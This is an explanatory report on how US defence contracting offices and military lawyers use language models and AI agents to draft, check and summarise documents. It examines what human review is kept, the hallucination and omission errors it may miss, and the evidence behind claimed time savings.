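# AI in Military Contracting and Legal Work: What Human Review Is Kept and Whether It Catches Errors

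## Who does contract and legal work in a defence department, and who answers for it?

A defence department buys most of its goods and services through written contracts, and making a contract largely means producing documents. Officials describe what the department needs, invite companies to bid, assess the bids, take legal advice and then write the contract. In the United States, the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) governs how federal agencies do this, and the Army, Navy and Air Force each add their own supplement. Some of these officials now use large language models to draft, check and summarise the documents. These models are AI systems trained on text that produce new text by predicting what comes next. Military lawyers use them in their work too. The Department of Defense, which now also calls itself the Department of War, holds that a person remains responsible for the result.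 The person responsible, and what they are responsible for, change at different stages of the contract.

### From a need to an award

In an invented example, an Army base wants a company to run its vehicle repair shops for five years and expects to pay about $120 million.

The base's logistics office starts by writing down what it wants. The central document is the work statement, which lists the tasks and the standard the company must meet. Under Defense Intelligence Agency procedures, the programme manager and technical staff write it. Together with market research and a cost estimate, it makes up the acquisition requirements package. DVIDS, the military's news service, describes the package in *Army AI prototypes speed up acquisition, enable faster capability delivery* as the documents that show what the government is buying and how the purchase satisfies the law. An official from the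 office that needs the service signs the package. The process is slow. In *AI in Contracting*, Jewell (2026), an Army contracting official in Detroit, writes of weeks spent on market research and months on a work statement. A package can run to hundreds of pages that repeat and sometimes contradict one another, and DVIDS links those contradictions to confusing invitations to bid, delays and possible legal challenges.

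The package then goes to the contracting officer, who has written authority to bind the US government to a contract. The contracting officer turns it into a solicitation (the invitation to bid, usually a "request for proposals") and issues it. The solicitation contains the work statement, the clauses that will govern the contract, and the factors the Army will use to judge proposals.

Companies reply with proposals, which the source selection evaluation board reads. Its members are officials who know the subject, in this case perhaps mechanics and fleet managers as well as cost analysts. They assess each proposal against the solicitation, record its strengths and weaknesses, and prepare notices with questions for the bidders. The chair tries to get the members to agree and signs the board's report.

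A separate official, the selection authority, picks the winner. For Army purchases of more than $100 million, *1.4 Source Selection Team Roles & Responsibilities* (2025), part of the Army's supplement to the FAR (AFARS), requires this official to be someone other than the contracting officer and bars them from delegating the role. An advisory council of senior officials sits between the board and the selection authority, except where the Army takes the cheapest acceptable bid. The selection authority compares the assessed proposals, decides, and signs a source selection decision document explaining why. Smaller purchases need fewer people. Under the Air Force's *1.4 Source Selection Team Roles and Responsibilities*, the contracting officer is also the selection authority for many purchases between $10 million and $100 million, so the same person may choose the winner and sign the contract.

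The selection authority may rely on the reports of the board and the council, but the codified Federal Acquisition Regulation's *15.308 Source selection decision* requires the decision to represent that official's "independent judgment". Under the Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 15* (2026), a revised Part 15 has applied to defence purchases in place of the codified one since 16 March 2026.

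Lawyers advise throughout the contracting process, most visibly just before the award. Many are civilian counsel employed by the department; the Navy, under NMCARS's *5201.602-1 Authority*, sends its contract documents to attorneys in its Office of General Counsel. Others are judge advocates, the uniformed lawyers of the armed services, who also handle courts-martial, advise commanders on operations and help service members with personal legal problems. For the repair-shop contract, a lawyer of either kind reads the proposed award and writes an opinion on whether it is legally sufficient, meaning whether it complies with statute, regulation and policy. The lawyer signs the opinion but doesn't approve the purchase. In the Army, under AFARS's *5101.602-2-90 Legal coordination*, the contracting officer must address counsel's objections, and both refer any they can't resolve to their superiors.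 The contracting officer alone decides matters of business judgment, such as whether the Army is paying too much for oil changes. A lawyer can comment on these matters, but such comments are not legal objections.

### What a signature does

The contracting officer then signs the contract. This signature differs in kind from the earlier ones because only contracting officers may sign, administer or terminate contracts for the government. The rule is in a revised Part 1 of the FAR, which the Department of Energy's *Part 1* (2025) reproduces. Defence contracting officers have used that revision in place of the codified text since 1 February 2026, under the Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 1* (2026).

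Under the codified text of the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Subpart 1.6* (2026), an appointing official gives each contracting officer a written certificate that states the limits of the officer's authority, and the officer can bind the government only within those limits. For authority above a low-value threshold, the Department of War requires contracting courses, two years' contracting experience and, with some exceptions, a bachelor's degree.

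If the head of the logistics office, who holds no certificate, tells a company to start repairing trucks on Monday, the Federal Acquisition Regulation classes this as an unauthorised commitment, meaning an agreement that does not bind the government, solely because the person who made it lacked the authority. A senior official can approve it afterwards, but only if certain conditions are met, including that the price is fair and that the money was available when the promise was made. Until it is approved, the company does the repairs at its own risk.

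Before signing a contract, a contracting officer must ensure that it meets every requirement of law and regulation, that the necessary approvals are in place and that funds are available. The revised Part 1, in the copy from the Department of Energy, also makes the contracting officer responsible for any action that the regulation directs without naming someone to do it.

No contracting officer can do all this alone, and the rules require the officer to ask for and consider advice from specialists in law, audit, engineering and other fields. Officers have therefore always relied on documents written by other people when they sign. Unlike those people, a language model holds no appointment and signs nothing. If a model drafts part of the evaluation report, the officials who sign the report and act on it are responsible for that part, however closely they read it.

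A contracting officer is "responsible" for an award only in a limited practical sense. If the award turns out to be unlawful, the government normally bears the cost, while the officer risks their career because the agency can end their appointment for unsatisfactory performance.

### After the award

The contract runs for five years, and the contracting officer cannot be in the repair shop to watch the work. The officer therefore designates a contracting officer's representative, in writing, to monitor the work and keep a file on it. The Department of War bars contractors' staff from this role. The representative can report that the company is three weeks behind on brake repairs, but cannot change the price, quantity, delivery dates or any other term. The designation letter must warn representatives that they may be personally liable for unauthorised acts. If the base wants to add a night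 shift, the contracting officer signs a modification.

A losing bidder can file a bid protest, which is a formal challenge to how the government competed or awarded a contract. The bidder can file it with the agency itself, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which is an arm of Congress, or the US Court of Federal Claims. None of them runs the competition again. According to Berrett-Koehler's *Understanding Government Contract Law*, the GAO considers whether a contracting officer's actions were rational or reasonable. The Public Contracting Institute's *Independent judgment of source selection authority* describes a protest in which the company Peraton argued that a selection authority had failed to exercise her own judgment. The GAO denied the protest in December 2022.

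The routes for protests may change. FedScoop's *Over 1,000 pages on FAR overhaul heads to formal rulemaking process* described rules proposed in 2026 as moving protests from the GAO to the agencies, but the passage it quotes from the proposal mentions only increasing confidence in agency protests. A statute also gives the GAO its power to hear protests, and a regulation cannot repeal a statute.

Courts decide protests largely on the administrative record, which consists of the documents the agency had when it made its decision. In the Air Force, the contracting officer must keep all the evaluation material that reached the selection authority, including dissenting opinions, as an official record. Nobody may alter that record, so corrections go into new documents. Working papers normally stay out of it unless they contain information that bears on the decision and appears nowhere else. The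 *1.4 Source Selection Team Roles and Responsibilities* also directs the contracting officer to take legal advice on whether to keep "any paper or digital document generated during the source selection". The document does not mention AI, but on a plain reading the quoted words would cover a draft produced by a language model.

### What the software does

During training, software adjusts a language model's internal numbers until the model is good at predicting the next word, or piece of a word, across an enormous body of text. When someone uses the model, it starts from the text they typed, calculates how probable each possible next piece is, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The output is fluent because the training text was fluent. Jewell tells his fellow contracting staff that the output follows the frequency of word combinations, which "may or may not be 'correct'".

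A hallucination is content that an AI system presents as fact but that its sources do not support, such as an invented regulation number or court decision. Jewell attributes hallucinations to novel questions, for which the model's training data contained nothing relevant. That is one cause, but models also get well-documented subjects wrong, because predicting the next word does not in itself involve looking anything up.

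Retrieval is the usual remedy. The tool's builders collect a library, such as the FAR and its supplements, and split it into passages. Software converts each passage into a list of numbers that roughly captures its meaning. When a user asks a question, the software converts the question the same way, finds the passages with the closest numbers, and gives them to the model along with the question. The model can then refer to this text as it writes its answer, and the tool can show the user which passages it drew on.

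This helps, but the search can still fetch the wrong passage, or the model can misstate the right one. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) treats these errors separately. A wrong passage may not look wrong. For example, the rule on contracting officers' authority is at 1.402-1 in the revised FAR that defence contracting officers now use, but at 1.602-1 in the codified text, which is still online. A tool whose library held only the codified text would give a defence user a real quotation and section number from the version that the department has set aside.

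An AI agent can also act. The model's output can include commands, such as "open this file" or "search the clause library", which surrounding software carries out. The software then feeds the results back to the model, and the cycle repeats until the task is finished. An agent preparing the repair-shop solicitation might read the requirements package, choose clauses, fill in the form and save it to the contract file. Darapaneni and colleagues insist on separating a model's output, an agent's decision and an agent's action. The distinction matters in contracting because a chatbot's error stays on the screen until somebody uses it, while an agent may already have saved its error to the contract file.

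### Where the person stands

Strictly, "human in the loop" means that a person must review or approve the AI's output before it takes effect. For example, a contracting officer reads the draft solicitation and either issues it or sends it back.

Under a looser arrangement, often called "human on the loop", the system runs by itself while a person monitors it and can intervene. For example, an agent might sort incoming invoices while a supervisor watches the queue. Each output takes effect unless the supervisor stops it, so an error the supervisor misses goes through as if it had been approved.

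A manager may also review only overall performance, such as a monthly error rate and a few sample documents. This can reveal that a tool keeps getting one clause wrong, but it will not stop a faulty contract from going out before the review, and the manager may never see that contract.

Officials do not always make clear which of these they mean. Patrick Colleran, an Army acquisition director, told DVIDS, "We're not removing humans from the loop," when discussing software that helps write requirements packages. According to the same story, contracting staff check the final package for accuracy. That meets the strict definition of a human in the loop, but the check could mean comparing hundreds of pages with their sources or only skimming them.

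### Two kinds of error, and one habit

An error of commission is a mistake visible in the output, such as a false statement or a misquoted clause. Suppose the draft repair-shop contract says that the contracting officer's representative may agree to price increases for extra work. The representative has no such power, and a reviewer who doubts the statement can look up the rule.

An error of omission occurs when the output lacks something it should contain. For example, the Department of War requires clause 252.201-7000 in the solicitation and the contract when the contracting officer expects to appoint a representative. If a draft solicitation leaves the clause out, a reviewer could check every line against its source, find each one accurate and still approve a defective solicitation. To notice the omission, the reviewer has to know from memory or a checklist what the document should contain.

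Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion with less checking than the task needs. Its strength among people who review documents has to be measured by experiment, but it could plausibly contribute to both kinds of error. A reviewer may accept the sentence about price increases because the rest of the draft reads well, or may assume the draft's list of clauses is complete and not check for missing ones.

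## Which contracting tasks do defence departments give to AI?

Defence contracting staff use AI at stages from the first description of a need to the paperwork that closes a finished contract. Most of the tools write or check documents before a contract is awarded. The examples here are American, and most come from Army Contracting Command, the Army's main buying organisation. Some tools are in everyday use, others are pilots, and the most ambitious, ATLAS, is still a plan.

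### From a prototype to a tool for all staff

By February 2023 the department had a working prototype of Acqbot, an AI contract writer. Rascon reported in the trade outlet MeriTalk that an official described it as one of several experiments to speed up buying.

In 2024 the start-up Ask Sage put its software on the Army's secure cloud. According to Breaking Defense's *Trust but verif-AI*, the software worked through a checklist of questions, such as which type of contract would suit the purchase, before it drafted a request for proposals. It then passed the draft to a second model with instructions to look for legal risks and breaches of the acquisition rules, and gave the user a list of doubtful passages. The Army said that its lawyers would still review every contract. Ask Sage's founder, Nicolas Chaillan, said, "The human is going to read the whole thing." Breaking Defense doubted this,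 because people routinely click "Okay" on privacy policies that they haven't read.

Army Contracting Command also ran competitions for ways to use CamoGPT, a chatbot the Army built for its own staff. In *Game On*, Rawlinson (2025) counts 85 entries in the first round and 225 in the second, which the Air Force joined. Entries were proposed uses and not necessarily finished tools, but the first winner, which summarises meeting transcripts, went into use across the command. Heather Duffy, an analyst who helped run the contest, warned that the AI is "not always accurate".

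Since December 2025 the whole department has had GenAI.mil, a website that gives staff access to commercial language models. It opened with Google's Gemini, and by early September 2026 the department had added ChatGPT and Grok. The department has cleared the site for controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret. This matters in contracting because bids contain prices and methods that companies keep from their rivals. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth expected everyone to "log in, learn it and incorporate it into your workflows immediately", according to his launch message, quoted in Lopez's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*.

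In its launch announcement, the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) said that retrieval and Google Search made the answers reliable, but retrieval cannot guarantee reliable answers.

Official counts of GenAI.mil users have risen quickly. The War Department's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership* put the total at more than one million after two months. On 26 June 2026 the CDAO (2026) reported over 1.6 million users, who had entered tens of millions of prompts. That is roughly 12 to 60 prompts each in six months, or at most two or three a week, so the average user was not relying on the site for daily work. Use may have become much more regular since then. Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, attributes that September figure to a top official, in a department of more than three million people. These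 counts cover the whole department, so they do not measure how many contracting staff use the site or identify what they use it for.

Staff can also build their own agents on GenAI.mil. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026) reported in April that the Pentagon had used the platform to create 100,000 of them. Some may be little more than chatbots with saved instructions and templates, since one contracting office can share an agent with another by sending only the text of its instructions.

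### Drafting requirements and solicitations

The 418th Contracting Support Brigade at Fort Hood, Texas, has three agents of this sort, which went live across the brigade on 8 April 2026, according to DVIDS (2026). One helps to write performance work statements, which describe the results a company must achieve and leave the method to the company. Contract specialists and the units that need the service can both use the agent. Other Army contracting offices can copy its instructions and adapt them to their own templates. If a template lacks a section, copying can quickly spread that omission to other offices.

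The brigade claims that the agents improve quality and compliance as well as speed, but it does not describe who checks a draft or how. The agents do not change who signs the requirements package or who issues the solicitation.

A separate Army effort covers the whole package of contract documents. ExecutiveGov's *Army Fast-Tracks Procurement With AI* traces it to an August 2025 call for solutions, in which the Army complained that drafting and review could take more than a year. In January 2026, staff at three Army contracting centres, Aberdeen, Detroit and Rock Island, began testing prototypes. These are mainly meant to carry a change through every document. If the logistics office raises the number of trucks in the repair-shop contract from 400 to 450, the software corrects the work statement, the cost estimate and any other document that gives the number. Contracting staff then check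 the final version.

In fiscal year 2025 the Army's Program Executive Office Enterprise, which runs the Army's business software, used one prototype to produce two contract awards for supplies. DVIDS reports that the Army has since moved on to services and a wider range of supplies. Services are a harder test because the requirements for a service, such as running a repair shop well, are harder to specify than those for a product such as a laptop.

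As of that February 2026 report, users had to download the finished documents and move them to the contract file by hand. Colleran, the acquisition director, wants the tool to fill in the solicitation and send the documents straight to the file. The manual transfer means a person handles each document before it enters the official file, although nobody designed it as a safeguard. An automatic transfer would need a deliberate approval step in its place.

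Army MAX extends further into the contracting process. A unit enters what it needs into an online form, and the AI turns the answers into a standard requirements document and sends it to the right contracting office. The office then drafts the solicitation with AI, checks it for accuracy and uses the system to post it on SAM.gov, the government's public contracting site, according to Federal News Network's *Army tests AI to speed up solicitation writing* (2026). The first pilot, in May and June 2026, produced a solicitation for latrine services at Joint Base Langley-Eustis in Virginia. In August the platform was still in development, and the Army hoped to declare it fully operational later that year.

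The Army's own account, *ACC is changing how it buys AI services* (Urbaniak, 2026), is less precise about the last step. It lists posting to SAM.gov among the AI's tasks, along with validating the requirement and flagging missing documents. The two descriptions are compatible if a contracting officer has to press a button before anything is posted. If the system posted drafts automatically, companies could read a faulty solicitation before anyone in the contracting office had. The Army also wants later versions to take companies' price quotes and connect to the system that generates awards. That would raise a similar question about whether anyone reads an award, which binds the government, before it is issued.

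CamoGPT's uses in drafting are smaller. One winning competition entry turns a performance work statement into a performance requirements summary, a table of the standards the company must meet. Another combines templates into determination documents, in which an official records that the conditions for some action exist. The second use needs more caution than it seems to. If a determination records the contracting officer's finding that only one company can do a job, a tool can write that finding in seconds, but the officer still has to examine the market and reach the conclusion before signing.

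De La Cruz (2025), in *ACC-RI workforce embracing*, describes a training session where Rock Island staff learned to use Ask Sage to draft and review justifications, the documents that explain why the Army wants to buy something without full competition. The trainer told staff that a person must verify the output.

The Acquisition Total Life cycle Automation System (ATLAS) would add AI throughout the Army's existing contract-writing software. It was still a concept in April 2026, when Army procurement leaders presented a plan for developing it, so it has no human check to examine yet.

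### Market research

Before the government writes a solicitation, acquisition rules require it to research who sells what it needs and on what terms, and to record the results. Teams often publish a request for information, which invites companies to describe what they can offer. Novak (2026), in *Decision Intelligence*, describes teams that read 50 to 100 or more responses and spend hundreds of hours summarising, copying and formatting, then only a few hours considering what the answers mean for the purchase.

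The 418th's market research agent helps write the resulting report. DVIDS describes it as a workflow available to contract specialists and the units they support. Novak explains how AI could do more of the work before the report. It could extract each company's claims from the responses, group similar claims, compare them side by side and link every conclusion to its source. Much of this is a proposal rather than current practice, and it includes mandatory points at which a person validates the output.

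Links to sources help a reviewer to check the companies named in a report, but not to find those it leaves out. Novak warns that AI may favour well-documented suppliers over newer or less visible ones. In the repair-shop purchase, a search could miss two capable local garages with poor websites. The report would be accurate about every company it named and still lead the Army to think that no small business could do the work. The Army uses market research to help decide whether to reserve a contract for small businesses, so the omission could shut the garages out of the competition. Someone who knows the local trade has the best chance of noticing that they are missing.

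### Checking clauses and compliance

Choosing clauses for a contract involves applying thousands of pages of text. The department's main tool for this is the Clause Logic Service, which uses rules rather than a language model. Contracting staff answer a fixed set of questions about the purchase, such as its value and where the work will happen, and the service applies its rules to those answers to select the clauses.

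Gill (2026) explains in *How to Improve Contract Clause Logic Software Automation* why general chatbots are poorly suited to this job. A contracting officer normally has to insert the official text of a clause word for word, but a model generates new text and may change the wording, which is an error even if the paraphrase reads well. Chatbots also have trouble telling versions of a clause apart, and the recent overhaul of the Federal Acquisition Regulation has added more versions.

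People are not very good at this task either. Contracting officers often copy pages of clauses from an old contract, including obsolete text and missing new requirements. In 2017, Gill, who works for the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax agency, began a project there to build software that checks the clauses in draft contracts. He reports that it has since led to the correction of more than 200,000 clause errors. This suggests that documents were not free of errors before AI arrived, but it is not an error rate, because the number of clauses checked is not given and the count cannot include errors that the software missed.

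The tax agency's software detects 114 features of a purchase from the words in the draft, which spares the user about 100 questions per document. It matches only exact keywords, so a rule that searches for "university" might miss a draft that says "college". Gill's preferred design would use a language model only to interpret the wording, such as identifying a college as a kind of university. Fixed rules would then select the clauses, and the software would insert the official text from a locked library. The contracting officer would keep the final decision.

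Staff use language models to look up rules. Army Contracting Command has loaded its main regulations into a CamoGPT workspace where staff can ask questions about them. On 26 June 2026 the CDAO began moving GAMECHANGER, a search tool with more than 50,000 defence policy documents, onto GenAI.mil. Users of both tools get an answer and must decide whether to open the source. Other tools review documents that a person has already written. One is Augmented Contract Review, which *Augmented Acquisition* (Haroun, 2026) describes based on tests with an Air Force squadron. Another is the third of the 418th's agents.

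### How a work statement passes through a review agent

The 418th's third agent reviews performance work statements. DVIDS does not describe how the agent works, so the following case is invented and assumes the usual design of a retrieval tool.

The logistics office has written a 40-page performance work statement for the vehicle repair shops, and a contract specialist uploads it to the agent. The agent already has instructions to compare the draft with the brigade's template, check that every task has a measurable standard, and cite a source for each finding.

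For each section of the draft, the software retrieves related passages from a library of regulations and templates, then gives the section and the passages to the language model with the instructions. For the section on brake repairs, it retrieves a passage that calls for measurable performance standards.

The model then flags a sentence that tells the company to repair brakes "promptly", because nobody could measure that, and suggests "within five working days" instead. It notes that the opening hours on page 6 differ from those in an appendix. It also flags the work statement for lacking clause 252.201-7000, on the contracting officer's representative. The clause is real and the purchase needs it, but it belongs among the solicitation's clauses, not in the work statement.

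People then review the model's findings. The specialist can see that "promptly" is too vague but can't approve the suggested five days, which is only the model's guess. The fleet manager knows that the base can spare a truck for three days at most and changes the number. Someone calls the shop to confirm its opening hours. The specialist looks up the clause, rejects the finding and makes a note to include the clause in the solicitation.

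The draft also leaves out the disposal of used engine oil. The brigade adapted its template from an office cleaning contract, which had no heading for this, and the search found no passage on the subject, so the agent produces no finding. A specialist who deals correctly with every item on the list will still send out a work statement that omits oil disposal. To catch the omission, someone has to read the draft with a repair shop in mind.

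The logistics office signs the requirements package, and the specialist saves it to the contract file. If the file contains only the final version, a later reader will see the three-day limit but not the model's five-day limit or the fleet manager's reason for changing it. Saving the list of findings with a line on each decision would take a few minutes and give the contracting officer better evidence than a signature that a person had reviewed the draft.

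### Summarising and assessing proposals

AI also helps evaluate bids. Defense One's *Did AI blow a $450M Army contract decision?* (2026) reports that the department has said it used AI for this in several recent solicitations. *Accelerating the Edge* (Groom, 2025) describes the Army's FAST TRACK tool, which compares proposals with the solicitation and drafts findings for evaluators. US Special Operations Command has told bidders that it may use AI to summarise their proposals, according to Burr & Forman's *Should the Government Use AI Tools to Evaluate Contract Proposals?* In February 2026, Program Executive Office Enterprise expected to fund two more tools for source selection within the fiscal year.

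One tool may both summarise and assess proposals, but these are different tasks. "The company offers 14 mechanics" is a summary that a board member can check against the proposal in a minute. Calling 14 mechanics a weakness is an assessment, which requires a view on how many the work needs. In either case, the evaluation board's members must accept, change or reject the draft before the chair signs the report.

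A summary can also do harm by leaving something out. If a bidder explains on page 212 that its mechanics can work nights at no extra cost, and the summary omits this, the board may never credit the company with a strength, because only a member who reads that page will know about the offer. Reading the proposal takes the time that the summary was supposed to save, so a board that uses summaries has to decide which parts of each proposal its members will still read in full.

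Before awarding a contract, staff also check whether the company is fit to hold one. They already use a simpler form of automation to help with this, a bot called the Determination of Responsibility Assistant (DORA). Jewell classes it as robotic process automation, meaning software that repeats an existing procedure. Such a bot can still work from bad data or a badly written rule, but it is less likely to invent a fact because it does not compose new sentences.

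### Closing out contracts

When the repair-shop contract ends after five years, the Army still has to confirm that the company did the work, settle the last invoices and release any money left over. Offices that fall behind on this process, called contract closeout, incur extra costs. One of the winning entries in the 2025 competition uses CamoGPT to write emails that keep closeout moving. Microsoft software sends the emails automatically and manages document sharing.

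Rawlinson describes this tool as a competition result that the command planned to promote through training sessions, and Groom still listed it among the command's winning solutions in December 2025. Neither describes a person reading each email before it goes out. That hardly matters for reminders, since a wrong date can be corrected with a phone call. An email wrongly telling the company that the Army had accepted its final invoice would be more serious, so it would make sense to let the software send reminders without review and hold anything about money for a contracting officer to check.

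### What the savings figures measure

The military's claims for these tools are large, and they rest on different kinds of evidence.

| Claimed saving | What it covers | Basis for the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks reduced to hours, sometimes minutes | Requirements-package prototypes | Army statement reported by DVIDS |
| Weeks or months reduced to days or weeks | Solicitations written with Army MAX | Army forecast reported by Federal News Network |
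| At least 40% of the time per contract | ATLAS | Target for a planned system |
| Over $30 million a year | Work of the Army's Intelligent Automation team | Army estimate of costs avoided |
| Months reduced to days | "Many tasks" on GenAI.mil | CDAO statement |

None of these figures comes with a comparison group or a count of errors. A fair test would give the same requirement to teams with and without the tool, time how long each team took to get an approved document, and count the mistakes in each document. The Army MAX pilot could have supplied at least part of this data, but Army Contracting Command declined to tell Federal News Network how much faster the latrine solicitation had been or whether the software had shown any bugs.

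*Army Contracting Enterprise Leaders Chart the Way Forward* (McCreary and Stock, 2026) gives both the 40% and the $30 million, but they are separate figures. The 40% is a target for ATLAS, and it could refer to staff hours or calendar time. According to figures reproduced by Haroun, the Air Force Test Center's lead time for a competitive source selection is 240 days. Cutting that by 40% would save 96 days. Cutting the hours that staff spend on documents by 40% might save far fewer, because companies would still need time to write their bids, and the bids would still have to wait until officials were free to read them.

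The $30 million is attributed to a separate team that builds automation tools. It is "cost avoidance", an estimate of what the Army would otherwise have spent, rather than money returned to the budget. The sum could be right. Spread over the Army's roughly 8,000 contracting professionals, it comes to $3,750 each, or about one hour a week at an assumed staff cost of $75 an hour. But McCreary and Stock give no method, so outsiders can't tell whether the estimate subtracts the time people spend checking the output.

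Jewell is more restrained, expecting AI to improve individual tasks rather than save thousands of hours on a whole process. His example is a bot that cuts one task from 30 minutes to five for hundreds of specialists. These figures are illustrative rather than measured, but a contracting office could check them by timing the task.

Checking time matters most for the claim about requirements packages. At three minutes a page, a person would need 15 hours to read a 300-page package once, without checking any sources. If the Army's "hours" include the human check, the check on a package that long must be quick or partial. If they exclude it, the real saving is smaller than the Army claims. The two early awards were for supplies and may have involved much shorter packages, so the claim could be accurate for them but unreliable for a five-year services contract.

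## What do military lawyers use AI for, and what must they check themselves?

Less has been published about AI in military legal offices than in contracting offices. Lawyers can use GenAI.mil like everyone else in the department, but that doesn't show that any of them use it to write legal opinions. Their duties are easier to establish because most of these duties come from professional rules that predate AI.

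### Who performs the legal review

The lawyers who do this work may change. In the memorandum *Directed Assessment and Alignment of Legal Functions to Enhance Legal Support* (11 March 2026), the Secretary of War told the Army, Navy and Air Force to review how they divide legal work between judge advocates and the lawyers under each department's general counsel. He recommended that the general counsels handle acquisition law, contract law and fiscal law, which governs what public money may pay for. Judge advocates would handle contracting and fiscal law on deployment and in other operational settings, along with military justice, military investigations and claims arising from military activity. The two sides could share some areas, such as Freedom of Information Act requests. Each would issue the deciding legal opinions in its own field, in coordination with the other.

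Under that division, a general counsel's lawyer would review the repair-shop contract at a base in the United States, and a judge advocate would review a similar contract for troops on deployment. A service secretary may depart from the recommendation after consulting the senior lawyers involved. The secretaries had 45 days to report back, with a plan for making any changes by 11 September 2026. The memorandum does not mention AI.

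### The tasks, one at a time

Two military lawyers have written about AI in their profession. Cranston's *Legal Ethics & Artificial Intelligence in Our Dual Profession* (2026), an outline for a class on military appeals, lists research, drafting, summarising and e-discovery (searching large collections of documents for evidence) among the benefits. DeLaCerda's *Large Language Models* adds emails, opening statements and closing arguments. Neither describes a particular office using AI for a particular case.

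For legal research, the closest documented tool is GAMECHANGER, which searches defence policy. Lawyers also need statutes and court decisions, which a library of policy documents may not include. Lawyers have discussed using chatbots to draft opinions, an obvious use, but there is no public evidence of an opinion that a model helped to write.

In contract actions that lawyers review, the documented uses of AI are on the contracting side. When a solicitation comes from Ask Sage's software, one model has written it and another has checked it for legal risks. The reviewing lawyer needs to know this, because a clean result from the second model is not legal advice.

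Administrative investigations, claims and records requests all involve reading large files, so AI could plausibly help with each. These examples are possibilities rather than reports of current practice:

- After a rifle goes missing, an investigating officer collects 40 witness statements, and a lawyer considers whether they support the officer's findings. A model could summarise the statements, but it might drop the one witness who saw the rifle locked away.
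- A farmer claims that an Army truck knocked down a wall. A model could extract the date and the repair estimate from the file. Someone must still check the date, because a late claim can fail.
- A journalist requests records about the repair-shop contract. A model could find documents and suggest what to black out, but a reviewer who sees only the search results cannot tell which documents it missed.

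The U.S. Army (2025) requires all personnel to take annual training in records management and controlled information. This training should help staff preserve AI-assisted documents, but it does not test whether software can answer a records request correctly.

DeLaCerda gives opening statements and closing arguments as examples of what a language model could draft in military justice. He was writing when the services' own chatbots were still experimental, and he thought avoiding language models might be the most prudent course in many cases.

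Some pieces in the Air Force Judge Advocate General's Corps' *JAG Reporter Archive*, such as *How AI Saved JA* and *JAG in the Box 2049*, are entries in a writing competition, though their titles could be mistaken for those of reports on work already under way. The competition asked people to imagine the corps on its hundredth anniversary, in 2049, according to JAG Reporter's *Civil Law* page.

### Guidance from the legal branches

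The Army's legal branch has its own AI policy, Policy Memo 26-01 from the Deputy Judge Advocate General. Cranston's summary says that a person must review the output, and that nobody may enter controlled, personal or health information into an unauthorised tool. Supervisors are responsible for how their staff use AI, and users must understand what a tool can and cannot do. Cranston's phrase "mandatory human review" could mean merely reading a draft for sense, which would not reliably expose an invented case, or opening every case the draft cites, which would.

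The Navy guidance that DeLaCerda cites dates from September 2023 and covers the whole department, not just its lawyers. It applies the ordinary rules on controlled information to language models and recommends against using commercial ones for any operational purpose. DeLaCerda is an Air Force lawyer, but his article gives his own views, not Air Force policy.

### What the professional rules require

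Military lawyers must follow rules of professional conduct that the services adapted from those of the American Bar Association (ABA). The Army's version, Army Regulation 27-26, also covers paralegals, interns and other staff in legal offices. In 2024 the ABA issued Formal Opinion 512, which explains how the ABA's rules apply to generative AI. The opinion does not bind the Army, but Cranston's class uses it. *Robots, Rules, and Responsibility* (Smith-Butler, 2025) sets out the duties in the opinion rule by rule. The duty concerning fees hardly matters to judge advocates, because they are paid a government salary.

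Rule 1.1 requires competence, which means a lawyer must know enough about the law and the tool to judge the output. Under Formal Opinion 512, the amount of checking depends on the tool and the task. A judge advocate who asks for a summary of a file they have just read can check it quickly, but one who asks for an opinion on an unfamiliar statute has to read the statute, open each authority in the draft and look for others that the draft omits. Specialised legal research tools also make mistakes, so their output still needs checking. DeLaCerda points out that the duty of competence may eventually count against lawyers who refuse to use AI, if the tools become good and common enough.

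Rule 1.6 protects the confidentiality of information about a client's case. Before a military lawyer types any of it into a model, DeLaCerda explains, the lawyer must check that the department has approved the tool for that information, if it is controlled. The lawyer must also find out who else could see the prompt or receive an answer based on it. Even an approved tool could reveal a defence lawyer's prompt about a weak alibi to the prosecutor, because lawyers on both sides of a case can belong to the same legal corps and use the same system.

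Removing names and other details from the prompt is an imperfect solution because, as DeLaCerda notes, the line between protected and unprotected facts is often unclear, and the model needs facts to write a useful argument. Many legal organisations also advise lawyers to get the client's informed consent before entering confidential information. An individual soldier's consent would be relevant if the soldier were on trial, but not in a contract matter, where the client is normally the Army itself.

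The supervision rules, 5.1 to 5.3, extend these duties to work done by others. If a paralegal uses a chatbot to draft a claims decision, the supervising lawyer must make sure that the paralegal knows the tool's limits and that someone competent checks the draft. A junior judge advocate is still bound by the rules even if a senior officer told them to use the software.

Rule 3.3, the duty of candour, forbids a lawyer to make a false statement of law to a court or tribunal and requires the lawyer to correct one already made. The lawyer must also disclose a binding decision that goes directly against their side if the opponent has not cited it. A lawyer who knew of such a decision would therefore breach the rule by filing an AI draft that left it out, even if the draft quoted every case correctly. A memo to a commander is not a court filing, but a lawyer still owes the client honest advice and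 independent judgment.

Judge advocates are also subject to military criminal law. *Generative AI at the DoW*, by the law firm Tully Rinckey, lists making a false official statement among the offences that could follow from a hallucination. This goes rather far, because that offence requires the person to know that the statement is false and to intend to deceive. Someone who honestly failed to notice an invented regulation would be more likely to be accused of neglecting their duty.

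### Court filings and invented citations

In *AI Use in Filings Before the Court*, the clerk of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, the highest military appeals court, reminds lawyers that they are responsible for the accuracy of documents written with AI. The clerk also reminds them that the court may punish the use of an AI-generated brief that misstates the law. According to the notice, a lawyer's signature certifies that they have reviewed the filing for truthfulness and accuracy.

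The notice is based on a less strict rule, Rule 38(a) of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces' *Rules of Practice and Procedure*. Under that rule, the signature certifies that the statements are true "to the best of the counsel's knowledge, information, or belief". A lawyer who had never opened a cited case could sincerely believe that it existed. The notice makes that a risky defence, although the rule does not list any review steps. One level down, the Air Force Court of Criminal Appeals' *Rules of Practice and Procedure* (2026) cover signatures and lawyers' conduct but have no rule devoted to AI.

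There is no widely reported case of invented citations in a court-martial or a military criminal appeal. The known examples come from civil cases involving the department, and in two of them the Army made the complaint.

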